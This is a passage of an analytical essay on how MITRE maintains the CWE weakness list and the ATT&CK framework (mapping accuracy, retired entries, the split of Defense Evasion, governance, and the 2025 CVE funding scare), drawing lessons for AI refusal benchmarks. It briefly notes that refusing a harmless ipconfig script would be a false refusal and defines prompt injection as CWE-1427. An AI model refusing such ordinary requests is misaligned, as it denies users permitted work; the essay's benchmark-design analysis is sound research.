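MITRE admits in its 2024 mapping guidance that mapping "is not done accurately at scale". The organisations that issue CVE records often add CWE labels, and NVD analysts and CISA may add others later. MITRE checks some of these labels every year when it ranks the most dangerous weaknesses.

For the 2025 ranking, MITRE collected 39,080 CVE records published over a year. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), automated scanning flagged 9,468 of them (24%) for review because their labels were too abstract, were commonly misused, or differed from the suggestion of an internal tool that searches descriptions for keywords. MITRE sent the flagged records to the 281 organisations that had issued them, and 170 replied, correcting or confirming the labels on 2,459 records.

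The 24% is not an error rate, because the scan could have flagged correct labels and missed incorrect ones. MITRE itself calls the keyword list imperfect. The 2,459 reviewed records would be better evidence, but MITRE counts corrections and confirmations together. Issuers also reviewed their own work. MITRE considers them the best judges because they know the products, but a study of rater agreement would need people to label the same records independently.

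These figures therefore don't measure how often issuers, NVD analysts and outside researchers choose different labels for the same vulnerability. A community group, CWE CVE Benchmark, is building a test set and leaderboard for mapping accuracy.

The review found that one issuer, with 1,884 records in the set, often gave a correct specific label and added its more general parent. The ranking counts every label, so this inflated the totals for general weaknesses, and MITRE removed the parent labels. The organisations understood the vulnerabilities but had different ideas about how many labels to give, which the mapping rules of a shared schema would need to specify.

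MITRE also gave the issuers suggestions from a language model with access to all of CWE. Reviewers did not always accept the suggestions, but MITRE thinks they were a good starting point. The model sometimes seemed to draw on details in linked references that human analysts would probably have missed for lack of time or expertise.

The level of detail can change the results even when the labels are correct. Before 2025, MITRE converted every label to the NVD's simplified view, which has roughly 130 entries. It replaced a label outside that view with its nearest ancestor in the view, or dropped the label if it had none. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) shows the effect on CWE-269, improper privilege management. In the 2025 data, 219 records had that label, but the count would have been 633 if it had included all of the entry's more specific children.

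Broad entries do make it easier to find a place for everything. *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types* (2020) reports that 98.8% of the 12,760 vulnerabilities that the NVD fully analysed in 2019 fitted the simplified view. This figure is not directly comparable with the 46% of exact matches in 2008, because it includes vulnerabilities that fit only under a broad class, which Loveless would have recorded as mismatches in the level of detail. A list of malware categories could likewise cover nearly every prompt and still be too coarse to explain why two benchmarks give different results.

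Labelling shows some signs of improvement. Issuers supplied their own CWE labels for 67% of records in the 2025 data, up from 53% the year before. Among labels for the 25 top-ranked weaknesses, the share that used discouraged entries fell from 10.2% to 5.4%. Part of that drop may come from the end of the conversion, which replaced specific labels with more general entries, but MITRE says the share still fell when it applied the old method to the new data.

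### Versions and retired entries

Each release of CWE has a version number and a public report of what changed. Some releases are small. Version 4.19.1, from January 2026, only corrected relationships in one view. Version 4.20, from April, added a view of weaknesses related to AI products but no new weaknesses.

MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announces CWE 5.0, which was released on 28 October 2026 and was still the latest version in late November. It added 16 weaknesses, including one for hardware designs that behave differently in simulation than in the finished circuit. It also added three views and nine groupings, and deprecated three weaknesses. MITRE says the total rose from 944 to 956, but adding 16 weaknesses and removing three would give 957.

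The release notes also count 1,179 entries with major changes, but these changes are less drastic than they sound, because MITRE classes most changes as major unless they affect only capitalisation or punctuation. For example, CWE-1, which MITRE retired long ago, is on the list because its mapping notes changed.

A deprecated entry keeps its number and gets "DEPRECATED" in front of its name, so old reports that use the number still make sense and readers can see that they should not use it for new work. MITRE retired three entries in version 5.0: CWE-377 (insecure temporary file), CWE-391 (unchecked error condition) and CWE-613 (insufficient session expiration). Loveless had used CWE-391 as his example of a bad entry in 2008 because it covered several distinct problems. MITRE took another eighteen years to retire it. Public criticism and a procedure for removing entries were evidently not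 enough to get a known fault fixed quickly.

### The new schema in CWE 5.0

Version 5.0 also changed CWE's schema, the fixed structure of the data files that security tools read. The new schema, 8.0, can break existing tools. For example, it renames the "Category" element to "Grouping", so a program that looks for the old name will not find it.

CWE entries can now list their dimensions explicitly, and a link between two weaknesses can record how they differ, for example that the child involves a more specific kind of resource. A similar approach could help sort out the mixture in Young and Moody's 22 categories.

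Another addition is an "Overlaps" relationship, for the uncommon cases in which weaknesses partly overlap. Christey's goal for the research view in 2008 was entries that did not overlap. The new relationship at least shows the remaining overlaps to anyone who counts labels.

MITRE gave users about eight weeks to prepare. It described the changes on 3 September and published a draft schema with sample data for testing. On the day of the release it also issued version 4.21, a parallel update in the old format, so that organisations would not have to switch at once. Some of the new information doesn't fit that format and appears there only as notes or in reduced form.

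## Techniques: how ATT&CK admits, separates and revises its entries

CWE's builders merged other people's lists, but ATT&CK began as a scoring aid for exercises on MITRE's own network. In 2010, MITRE set up a research environment called FMX, where researchers could test tools on a live part of its network. One team imitated known groups of attackers, and another tried to detect them, on the assumption that the attackers had already broken in. Strom and colleagues recount this history in their design paper, revised in 2020. The main measure of success was how well the defenders detected documented attacker behaviour, so it helped if both teams used the same names for the same actions.

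MITRE created the first ATT&CK model in September 2013, for Windows computers in company networks. It released a refined version to the public in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. In 2017 it added Mac and Linux, along with a separate model for mobile devices. It added cloud services in 2019 and a model for industrial control systems in 2020.

Enterprise ATT&CK, which covers company networks and cloud services, has grown a great deal since then. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in version 20, released on 13 October 2026. The mobile and industrial models each have 12 tactics and 78 techniques.

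### Goals, methods and programs

MITRE defines each tactic by what "the adversary is trying to" do. The table paraphrases these definitions and shows which tactics appear among the ten categories that CyberSecEval 1 took from ATT&CK in 2023. CyberSecEval 1's "evasion" category corresponds to Defense Evasion, a tactic MITRE has since split in two.

| Tactic | The attacker's goal | In CyberSecEval 1? |
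|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning an attack | Yes |
| Resource Development | Obtain resources to support an attack | No |
| Initial Access | Get into the network | No |
| Execution | Run malicious code | Yes |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold | Yes |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions | Yes |
| Stealth | Hide by looking like normal activity | Under "evasion" |
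| Defense Impairment | Break security tools so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening | Under "evasion" |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | No |
| Discovery | Learn about the victim's systems | Yes |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the victim's systems | Yes |
| Collection | Gather useful data | Yes |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems and control them | Yes |
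| Exfiltration | Steal data | Yes |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data | No |

MITRE added the Impact tactic to ATT&CK in 2019. Until then, ATT&CK mostly described attackers who wanted to steal information, and its tactics did not cover attacks that disrupt or destroy, such as ransomware and disk wiping. CyberSecEval 1 left Impact out four years later, which is why it has no ransomware category.

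Some techniques have sub-techniques, which describe more specific methods. OS Credential Dumping, for example, means extracting login data from an operating system. One of its sub-techniques is reading the data from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A technique can serve several tactics, but a sub-technique has only one parent technique. Strom and colleagues set this one-parent limit because multiple parents would have made the model complicated and hard to maintain.

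In ATT&CK, a procedure is the specific way an attacker carried out a technique. Strom and colleagues give the example of APT28, a Russian state hacking group, using the Windows scripting tool PowerShell to insert code into LSASS and read login data from its memory. This one procedure involves three entries: PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory.

ATT&CK lists programs separately from techniques and links each program to the techniques it carries out. Version 20 lists 971 programs. The design paper divides them only into malware and tools (programs that defenders or ordinary users might also run), and has no headings for ransomware or spyware. A benchmark maker who wants to sort requests by type of program would therefore have to find those types elsewhere, but could use ATT&CK to look up what a known piece of ransomware does.

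Some techniques are harmless on their own. The ipconfig command, which displays a Windows computer's network settings, falls under System Network Configuration Discovery because attackers use it to study a network they have entered. People also run it to fix a faulty connection. A request for a script that runs ipconfig would match an ATT&CK technique, but refusing it would usually be a false refusal.

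### Evidence of real use

MITRE wants ATT&CK to describe what attackers do or are likely to do. It draws mainly on public reports about advanced persistent threat groups, and also on conference talks, blogs, social media, code repositories and malware samples. When MITRE records that a group used a technique, it should cite a public source that readers can check. It does not accept leaked or classified material as a basis for these records.

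A requirement for public proof would exclude a lot, since the vast majority of incidents never become public. Strom and colleagues therefore distinguish four grades of evidence:

- **Reported:** public sources describe attackers using the technique.
- **Reported, non-public:** private sources describe its use, and public sources show that the technique exists.
- **Underreported:** attackers are probably using it, but reports are lacking, for example because the information is sensitive.
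- **Unreported:** no source, public or private, shows that attackers use it. This grade can include new methods published by red teams, which test an organisation's security by attacking it.

The last grade fits poorly with MITRE's description of ATT&CK as based on real-world observations. Strom and colleagues defend including published red-team methods on the grounds that attackers have adopted such methods before. The editors have to judge how useful an unreported technique is and how likely attackers are to use it. They can also accept less specific evidence for Linux and Mac, which have fewer reported incidents than Windows. In practice, the editors strongly prefer evidence of observed use but don't always require it.

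Even so, evidence from real attacks can reveal gaps in a benchmark. For example, ATT&CK has entries for firmware tampering, which the malware benchmarks barely cover.

New kinds of attack also lead to new entries. Version 19, from April 2026, added techniques for querying public AI services and for generating content. *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), an article by the security software vendor D3 Security, explains that the content entry applies whether attackers write the material themselves, get it from someone else or use AI. The entry describes the behaviour, so MITRE would not need a new one each time attackers changed tools.

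Strom and colleagues encourage people in other fields to borrow their method, but would not call every result an ATT&CK model. In a field with few known attacks, such as building control systems, much of the list might have to come from theory or red-team tests. Other fields have plenty of evidence, but it does not concern computer intrusions. Strom and colleagues give the example of AMITT, a model of misinformation campaigns that the Credibility Coalition built using ATT&CK's methodology.

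### Separating one technique from another

When MITRE learns of a new behaviour, it can add a technique, add a sub-technique or widen an existing entry. Strom and colleagues list six factors to consider: the objective, the actions involved, who uses the behaviour, what it requires, how to detect it and how to prevent it. They also ask whether defenders would think of the behaviour as separate.

They illustrate the method with SQL injection (CWE-89) and process injection, which means executing malicious code inside a harmless program that is already running. The table groups their observations under the six factors.

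| Factor | Process injection | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Hide malicious code, or gain another program's permissions | Mainly to get into a system from outside |
| Actions | Several variants, most of which follow the same sequence | Many kinds of malformed input |
| Use | Many groups use it | Attackers use it against public web servers; reports of use inside networks are scarce |
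| Requirements | A running program and normal features of the operating system | A flaw in a web application |
| Detection | Live data on running programs | Web and database logs; similar for all variants |
| Mitigations | Difficult, because legitimate software uses the same features | Secure programming prevents many cases |

Process injection is its own technique in ATT&CK because its variants all load malicious code into a live process. This distinguishes them from related methods that start a new process. Those methods give defenders different opportunities to detect and stop them. Strom and colleagues concluded that the variants should be sub-techniques.

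ATT&CK treats SQL injection as a detail of a broader entry, Exploit Public-Facing Application, which covers attacks on flaws in systems that outsiders can reach. Strom and colleagues saw it as one way to attack such systems, and found that its variants did not call for fundamentally different defences. They suggest citing CWE and similar lists for the specifics.

MITRE gives SQL injection its own entry in CWE but only mentions it in ATT&CK. This is reasonable because the lists have different uses. A programmer has to know exactly which mistake to fix, while an analyst tracing a break-in may need to know only that the intruder came in through a web server. Benchmark makers would likewise need to agree on what their categories are for before deciding whether, say, keyloggers should be separate from other spyware.

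The six factors do not settle every case. They have no weights or thresholds, and Strom and colleagues call the process "as much of an art as it is a science". Process injection was already in ATT&CK when they analysed it, so the example explains an existing decision but does not test whether others would reach the same decision.

In October 2025, Cat Self of MITRE presented a plan to revise that decision too, by dividing process injection into two techniques, one for manipulating memory within a process and one for pointing a process to different code. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* summarises the talk.

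### Versions and retired entries

Each ATT&CK entry has its own version number, starting at 1.0. MITRE raises the first part of the number when it changes a technique's name or scope, including the tactics it belongs to, and the second part when it adds examples, references or advice on detection. Several edits between two releases count as one.

MITRE created the *Impair Defenses* entry in February 2020, and by April 2025 it had reached version 1.7. The version number indicates that MITRE had revised the entry several times without officially changing its scope.

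ATT&CK as a whole also has version numbers. According to MITRE's *Version History*, version 1.0 dates from January 2018, and since 2021 MITRE has published a major release every April and October. Smaller releases mostly correct typos and data. MITRE keeps copies of the website from version 3.0 on, so researchers can check what a label meant when someone assigned it.

Two more version numbers describe the data format. One gives the version of STIX, a standard that another organisation, OASIS, maintains for exchanging information about threats. The other tracks MITRE's own extensions to STIX. Because the numbers are separate, MITRE can update a description without suggesting that the change might break someone's software. MITRE's *Versioning Philosophy* concedes that the system often confuses users.

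MITRE retires an entry by revoking it when another entry replaces it, or by deprecating it when nothing does. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April lists nine revoked techniques in the industrial model, each with a named replacement. For example, Default Credentials became a sub-technique of the new technique Insecure Credentials. Software can automatically follow the link from a revoked entry to its replacement, but users have to decide what to do with their old labels for deprecated entries.

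Deprecated entries disappear from the website's main menus and tables but stay in the data. MITRE can also restore them, as it did in version 20 with the mobile technique Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had last appeared in version 11 (2022).

Some revisions have affected many entries at once. MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020 because some techniques had become very broad while others described one specific behaviour. MITRE's *Updates* (2020) explains why MITRE added new entries, for example because it had separated a behaviour from an existing description. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports that version 18, released in October 2025, replaced the detection advice in techniques and deprecated Data Sources, a whole class of entry. D3 Security quotes ATT&CK's lead, Adam Pennington, as warning that these changes were the "most likely to break your products".

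### Why MITRE split Defense Evasion

In version 19, MITRE replaced Defense Evasion with Stealth and Defense Impairment, the largest recent change to the tactics. Defense Evasion was already the largest tactic in September 2020, with 34 techniques on MITRE's poster of the Enterprise matrix (MITRE, 2020). The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre within MITRE, later counted 44 techniques in Defense Evasion and 31 in Discovery, the next largest tactic.

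Defense Evasion had problems besides its size. According to D3 Security's account of her talk, Self said that it had become a "dumping ground" for many kinds of behaviour. She also argued that it did not meet ATT&CK's definition of a tactic. A tactic should be a goal at some point in an attack, but attackers try to avoid detection throughout.

MITRE had split a tactic before for similar reasons. In the original model, Exfiltration included gathering data as well as removing it from the network. Strom and colleagues explain that these actions have different motives, can happen at different times and give defenders separate chances to notice them, so MITRE made Collection its own tactic.

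The new division depends on whether the attacker leaves the victim's security tools working. Stealth covers techniques that blend in with normal activity without interfering with those tools, such as disguising a malicious file as an ordinary document. Defense Impairment covers techniques that disable the tools or make them unreliable, such as switching off antivirus software.

Self's objection to Defense Evasion could also apply to Stealth, since attackers may want to stay hidden throughout an attack. The new tactics describe the attacker's actions more clearly, but that does not make hiding a separate stage.

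The boundary is also hard to apply in some cases. MITRE puts clearing a user's command history under Stealth, but puts clearing Windows event logs and preventing command history from being recorded under Defense Impairment. MITRE explains that Stealth covers selective removal of traces that leaves the system looking normal. An analyst who reads only that "the attacker deleted the logs" may not have enough information to choose between the two. The Exploitation for Stealth technique also includes suppressing logging, even though the definition of Stealth excludes compromising the data that defenders collect.

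MITRE lists some techniques under more than one tactic, so defenders can look up a technique by any of its goals. In a refusal benchmark, a prompt placed in two categories would count twice in an average of category rates unless the benchmark's makers adopted a rule for such cases.

The final arrangement differs from the one Self presented. She proposed deleting Modify Registry, a technique for changing Windows settings, because a review of 269 recorded procedures found that attackers almost always changed the settings to achieve something else. MITRE kept it and now lists it under Defense Impairment. It also put Debugger Evasion, which helps malware avoid analysis, under Stealth, although the proposal had placed it with the techniques for impairing defences. MITRE had invited comments on how to make the changes, but these differences alone don't show whether the comments led to them.

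### What happened to the identifiers

Most techniques kept their identifiers and simply moved to a new tactic. The main exceptions, according to D3 Security and Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, were these:

| Before version 19 | From version 19 |
|---|---|
| Defense Evasion, TA0005 | Retired, but Stealth reuses the identifier TA0005 |
| No separate tactic for breaking defences | Defense Impairment, TA0112 |
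| Impair Defenses, T1562, and two of its sub-techniques | Merged into Disable or Modify Tools, T1685 |
| Other sub-techniques of T1562 | Revoked and reissued under new identifiers |
| Exploitation for Defense Evasion, T1211 | Renamed Exploitation for Stealth; the new T1687 covers exploits that break defences |

MITRE published a crosswalk, a file that pairs old entries with new ones. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* also compares versions 18 and 19 technique by technique. Users can apply the crosswalk automatically to a merged technique such as T1562. T1211 is harder to convert, because someone has to check whether each old use of the label referred to hiding or to breaking defences.

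Elastic makes software that searches computer logs for signs of an attack, using detection rules that raise an alert when a certain pattern appears. Many of these rules have ATT&CK labels. Elastic updated the labels on the rules it supplies, but customers had to correct the labels on their own rules by hand. It told them to start with rules labelled T1562, then decide whether the behaviour in each remaining Defense Evasion rule avoided detection or disabled a defence. Some rules belonged under other tactics, such as Execution or Lateral Movement.

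Reusing TA0005 caused a less obvious problem. Each alert in Elastic's system stores a copy of its rule's label, so changing the rule doesn't change old alerts. A search for TA0005 can therefore return older alerts labeled Defense Evasion and newer ones labeled Stealth.

Suppose a company receives 100 Defense Evasion alerts a month, of which 60 concern hiding and 40 concern disabling security tools. After the company relabels its rules, its monthly count of TA0005 alerts drops from 100 to 60, even though the attackers' behavior has not changed. Elastic advises customers who want both kinds of alert to search for TA0005 and TA0112 together.

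Because ATT&CK reused the identifier, rules and reports that refer to TA0005 still work. But a new identifier for Stealth would have made the change in meaning visible. Such visibility matters more for a refusal benchmark than for a security team's daily alerts, because researchers use benchmarks to compare results over several years. CWE's practice of leaving a retired entry's number with that entry is safer to copy.

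If the "evasion" label in CyberSecEval 1 were split in a similar way, someone would have to read all of the about 100 requests that have it and decide whether each user wants to hide or to break defences, which a short prompt may not reveal. MITRE's crosswalk could not sort these prompts because it maps techniques, and they are labelled only with a tactic.

### How consistently people and software apply the labels

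Reading reports about attacks and labelling them with ATT&CK entries is one of the main tasks of security analysts, according to *Constructing Multi-label Hierarchical Classification Models for MITRE ATT&CK Text Tagging* (2026). Strom and colleagues give analysts several rules for this work:

- If a report is too vague to identify a sub-technique, use the parent technique. Do not assign the same procedure to both.
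- Assign several techniques if a behaviour has several relevant aspects. For example, an attacker might control a machine through web traffic on port 8088, which is not the usual port for such traffic. This counts as both Web Protocols and Non-Standard Port.
- Do not assume that an attacker used a technique unless the report states it or nothing else could have happened. If a report mentions web traffic but no port, the analyst should not assume that it was the usual one.

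These rules would also suit the labelling of prompts. A vague request for "something to steal passwords" could get a broad label, so the labeller would not have to guess whether the user wanted a keylogger or a phishing page.

Even with rules, people can apply the wrong labels. *TTPs Study* (2025), from the German university FAU, gives preliminary results from exercises in which 44 computer science students, over three years, reconstructed attacks from digital traces. The students recognised about 80% of the procedures but misclassified about two-thirds when mapping them to ATT&CK techniques. If the two-thirds refers to the procedures they recognised, they correctly labelled only about 27% of all the procedures.

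The students were much better at noticing what an attacker had done than at choosing the right label. Experienced analysts might do better, and the sample was small. The study reports errors, which are different from rater disagreement because two students could choose the same wrong technique. The FAU team plans to test whether changing the classification's design would reduce mistakes, and how much the subjectivity of its creators and users affects the results.

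Makers of a shared schema could measure agreement between annotators before releasing it. *CTI-HAL* (2025), a dataset of hand-labelled attack reports, did this using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

Researchers have also tried to automate the labelling. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reviews 417 papers that used ATT&CK, including 126 on threat intelligence. Some of the tools cover most of ATT&CK, while others cover only a small part. RADAR, which classifies network activity, covers 13 techniques across six tactics, compared with the 227 techniques now in Enterprise ATT&CK. High accuracy on so few techniques would be weak evidence of how well software could apply the whole list.

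A shortage of labelled reports makes it harder to train these tools. Jiang and colleagues describe one team that compensated by combining the votes of several classifiers, and another that generated extra training examples. Revisions to ATT&CK can make the shortage worse. After the April 2026 split, developers can use the crosswalk to update a training example labelled T1562, but they have to reread one labelled T1211 to check whether the label still applies.

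## Who decides what goes into CWE and ATT&CK, and who pays

MITRE invited comments on its plan to split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic, but ATT&CK's users had no vote. After the split, Elastic's customers had to relabel their detection rules. CWE, by contrast, has a board that votes, mostly on the direction of the programme. The US government funds CWE under a contract that nearly lapsed in April 2025.

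### How a new weakness gets into CWE

People outside MITRE can submit weaknesses to CWE and join working groups that help prepare new entries. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to a language model in text the model is processing, was included only as an example under existing weaknesses in version 4.15, released in July 2024. It got its own entry, CWE-1427, in version 4.16 that November. The entry covers products that build prompts in which the model can't tell a user's input from the developer's instructions.

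According to the CWE Program's *News & Events* (2024), an AI working group helped prepare both releases. Organisations involved in CWE and CVE had founded the group by June 2024 to find and fill gaps in CWE's coverage of AI, and anyone interested could email to ask about joining. The release notes credit the group as a whole and don't mention objections or rejected proposals. In a September 2025 email to the CWE community, the CWE Program (2025) thanked the group again, this time for helping with a release that added an entry on insecure settings for AI models.

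Another group works on root cause mapping, CWE's term for matching a vulnerability to the weakness behind it. Intel, Microsoft, Red Hat, Rapid7, CISA and HSSEDI, the institute that runs CWE, set up the group in 2024. Its tasks include working out how CWE's hierarchy and content must change to make mapping more accurate. Several of its founders issue CVE records, so some of the organizations that apply the labels also help to improve them.

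Working groups can only advise the CWE Board. The CWE/CAPEC Program's *CWE/CAPEC Board Charter* (2022), which also covers CAPEC, a sister list of attack patterns, requires them to get the Board's approval for any change that could help or harm the programme. A group sends the Board its recommendation and a deadline for replies. Board members who have doubts are expected to discuss them until they reach a consensus, but if nobody replies in time, the recommendation passes.

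This rule keeps busy volunteers from holding up the work, but it also lets a change pass without anyone on the Board having read it. The charter has no separate procedure for voting on individual entries, so the staff who run CWE make the routine decisions. They work at HSSEDI, a research institute that MITRE operates. The CWE Program's *CWE User Experience Working Group* describes the institute as CISA-funded and lists a MITRE employee, Alec Summers, as CWE's lead.

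### The CWE Board

The Board had 13 members in August 2025, according to the CWE Program's *CWE Board*. They came from companies such as Intel and NVIDIA, from CISA and NIST, and from a university, a training organisation and several industry bodies. Summers was the moderator and the only member from MITRE.

Board members are unpaid and have no term limits. To join, a candidate needs a nomination from a voting member from another organization, then an interview and a vote. A rejected candidate must wait a year before trying again.

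Board members serve as individuals and keep their seats if they change jobs, but each organisation has only one vote. If an organisation's members can't agree how to vote, it loses its vote on that decision. MITRE had two seats when the charter took effect in 2022, and so one vote. It also serves as the Board's secretariat, preparing the agenda and administering the votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, and more than half of the eligible members have to take part. With 13 members from 13 organisations, seven would have to vote, and four votes could pass a proposal. Forcing a member out takes two-thirds of the votes.

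The CWE Program publishes an archive of the Board's discussions, but members vote on a private mailing list. They can also hold closed sessions, where usually no notes are taken. Outsiders can therefore follow much of the debate without learning how each organisation voted.

### ATT&CK's editors and contributors

ATT&CK has no equivalent of the CWE Board's votes. Suppose a company that investigates break-ins sees intruders use an unfamiliar method on Macs and wants to add it to ATT&CK. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises the company to contact MITRE before writing much, in case the editors are already working on the same method. The company's chances of having it accepted are good because MITRE especially wants Mac and Linux material.

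The editors then decide how to treat the method, using the factors Strom and colleagues set out. If they accept it, they show the company the final version and credit it as a contributor. If they turn it down, the company can argue with them but can't ask for a vote.

ATT&CK's lead, Adam Pennington, called the project "heavily community driven" in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*, a 2023 interview for its tenth anniversary. He said that contributions often arrive by email. Large teams at MITRE maintain the different parts of ATT&CK.

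MITRE also sets the release schedule. Pennington said it had tried shorter and longer gaps between releases before settling on six months, which suited both companies that build ATT&CK into their products and people who want new information quickly. MITRE considered its users' needs but gave them no formal say in the schedule.

### The Advisory Council

On 25 February 2026, MITRE (2026) announced an ATT&CK Advisory Council with twelve members. Eight work for companies: Microsoft, Google, Recorded Future, JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare, CrowdStrike, Huntress and Tidal Cyber. One works for CISA, and another is a computer security scholar at Purdue University. The other two are Pennington and MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy.

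The Council advises on ATT&CK's long-term strategy, content, methods, quality standards, community engagement, transparency and sustainability. It has no governing authority. MITRE promises to consider its recommendations but can reject them.

MITRE calls the Council independent, but two of its members are MITRE staff, and one of them runs ATT&CK. The announcement doesn't explain how MITRE chose the members, how long they will serve or whether they will publish their advice. If they don't publish it, outsiders won't be able to tell when MITRE has gone against it.

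ATT&CK had been public for almost eleven years and was already widely used when MITRE announced the Council, so it did not need a council to spread. This doesn't show whether the lack of one helped or hindered its adoption. The idea of splitting Defense Evasion didn't come from the Council either, since MITRE presented that plan four months before the announcement.

### Terms of use

Both schemes are free to use, including in commercial products. The CWE charter makes the secretariat responsible for protecting the intellectual property that contributors transfer to CWE while keeping it public and free. MITRE's terms of use allow any person or organisation to use ATT&CK at no charge.

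MITRE restricts the use of ATT&CK's name more than the use of its content. ATT&CK is a registered trademark, and MITRE doesn't let others put it in the names of their products, services or companies, or suggest that MITRE endorses them. Meta could therefore take ten categories from ATT&CK for CyberSecEval, but it could not have put "ATT&CK" in the benchmark's name.

Free access also gives users some protection if a steward runs out of money, because they can keep using the copies they have and old labels keep their meaning. They would still lack new entries, corrections and someone to settle disputes. Any group that took over ATT&CK's content without MITRE's agreement would also have to rename it.

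### The contract scare of April 2025

On 15 April 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned the CVE Board that MITRE's support for CVE might be interrupted because a government contract was about to expire. The warning leaked almost immediately, according to a Board member's account in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025).

In *Vulnerability Enumeration Conundrum* (2025), van der Stock, Fox and other open-source software leaders wrote that CWE was funded through the same programme as CVE and faced the same risk. They thought that without CVE numbers, security tools would fail to recognise newly discovered vulnerabilities. Losing CWE would have caused harm more slowly, since few open-source developers work with it directly. Researchers use it to learn which mistakes are common and how to prevent them.

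The contract was worth $57.8 million and was due to expire the next day, with an option to extend it to 16 March 2026. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that CISA used the option, which added 11 months. The money also supported CVE, so the contract's value does not show what CWE alone costs.

The CVE Board met that afternoon, and its minutes record that there would be no interruption (CVE Board, 2025). A CISA representative told the meeting that support for CVE went "straight up to the top" of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. In a statement reported by Lyons for The Register, MITRE announced that CVE and CWE had avoided a break in service, but it did not mention ATT&CK.

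MITRE and CISA explained the episode differently. Barsoum said CISA had found "incremental funding" to keep the programmes running. Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said there had been no funding problem, only "a contract administration issue" that CISA resolved before the contract lapsed. Either way, people who depended on the lists had a day's notice that the service might stop.

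Members of the CVE Board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to reduce the programme's reliance on a single government sponsor, eSecurity Planet reported. The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case new ones stopped being issued. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already developing its own system for identifying vulnerabilities and has since launched it.

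### Funding and stewardship since the scare

CISA and MITRE replaced the temporary extension with a new contract. According to minutes of a January 2026 CVE Board meeting, participants were told that funding would not run out in March and that plans extended well beyond then (CVE Board, 2026).

CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) adds that CVE appears to have become a protected item in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a Board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said CVE had previously competed with other projects for leftover money. He called the new arrangement "a huge change", and the Foundation began to reconsider its plans.

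The contract is secret, and an anonymous source described it to CSO Online as "a mystery contract with a mystery number". At the January meeting, a CVE Board member asked again to see it, and MITRE, as the secretariat, replied that it could not share the contract. Other board minutes record that a member had filed a freedom-of-information request about MITRE's work and pay, which the government rejected as too vague.

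The reports of protected funding concern CVE, and this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether CWE has the same protection. CWE was at least active in October 2026, when MITRE released version 5.0.

ATT&CK's funding is even less clear. MITRE's FAQ explains where ATT&CK's content comes from and who may use it, but not who pays for it. MITRE's April 2025 statement didn't mention ATT&CK, which is weak evidence that ATT&CK did not depend on the same contract. The announcement of the Advisory Council mentions the programme's sustainability but not its funding.

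CISA intends to stay in charge of CVE. In September 2025 it said it was considering other sources of money alongside government funding, according to MeriTalk's *CISA unveils roadmap to modernize CVE program*. A year later it published a framework for improving the programme, including its governance. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) lists some of the proposed measures, such as how quickly the programme makes decisions and whether it identifies and resolves conflicts of interest. CISA set no targets or deadlines for them. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that many of the measures could already be calculated but that the results aren't public.

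In June 2026, DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) reported on a plan for Congress to write CISA's role in CVE into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for CVE to adapt, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). CVE Board members had raised a similar concern in January about draft legislation, which they said nobody had discussed with the programme.

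A law might make CISA's commitment harder to drop, but it would not remove the dependence on one agency. CSO Online reported in March that CISA had lost funding and staff and had lacked a Senate-confirmed director for more than a year. In October, DiMolfetta's *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee CISA's work on tracking software flaws, was due to leave.

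### One steward or shared control

The best argument for a single steward is that it keeps the list consistent. When many people took turns maintaining the early drafts of CWE, they classified similar weaknesses in different ways. ATT&CK's editors could enforce rules across the whole list, such as allowing each sub-technique only one parent. They could also make an unpopular change without first getting agreement from every company that would have to update its software.

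A single steward can also act quickly, but MITRE's record is mixed. It released the new tactics six months after presenting the Defense Evasion plan, and it took eighteen years to retire the faulty entry CWE-391.

In September 2025, CISA argued for government stewardship of CVE on the grounds that it answers to the American people, while private organisations have conflicts of interest and put "shareholder value over national security". This is a reasonable objection to handing CVE to a security company. It is less convincing against the CVE Foundation, a non-profit without shareholders, although companies that funded such a body might still expect something in return.

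Users outside the United States also gain little from accountability to the American people. CSO Online's anonymous source said that some Europeans did not want their technical data to depend on a list funded by the US government. People had reportedly begun to discuss changing an EU product security law to refer to ENISA's identifiers instead of CVE's. RSIS's *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025), by a scholar at a Singapore institute, also warned of the danger of depending on a single registry worldwide.

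Several critics want to keep a common list but share the responsibility for it. Van der Stock and colleagues called for a neutral, global solution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out that the US government has always been CVE's only funder. It proposes that other countries contribute money and staff to a new global catalogue with more inclusive and transparent governance. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, asks for stable and transparent funding in *Strengthening the CVE Program* but favours working with CISA.

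Rival lists would be a worse solution. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told Lyons that the alternatives announced after the scare could lead to "split-standards", which would defeat the purpose of having one reference for each vulnerability.

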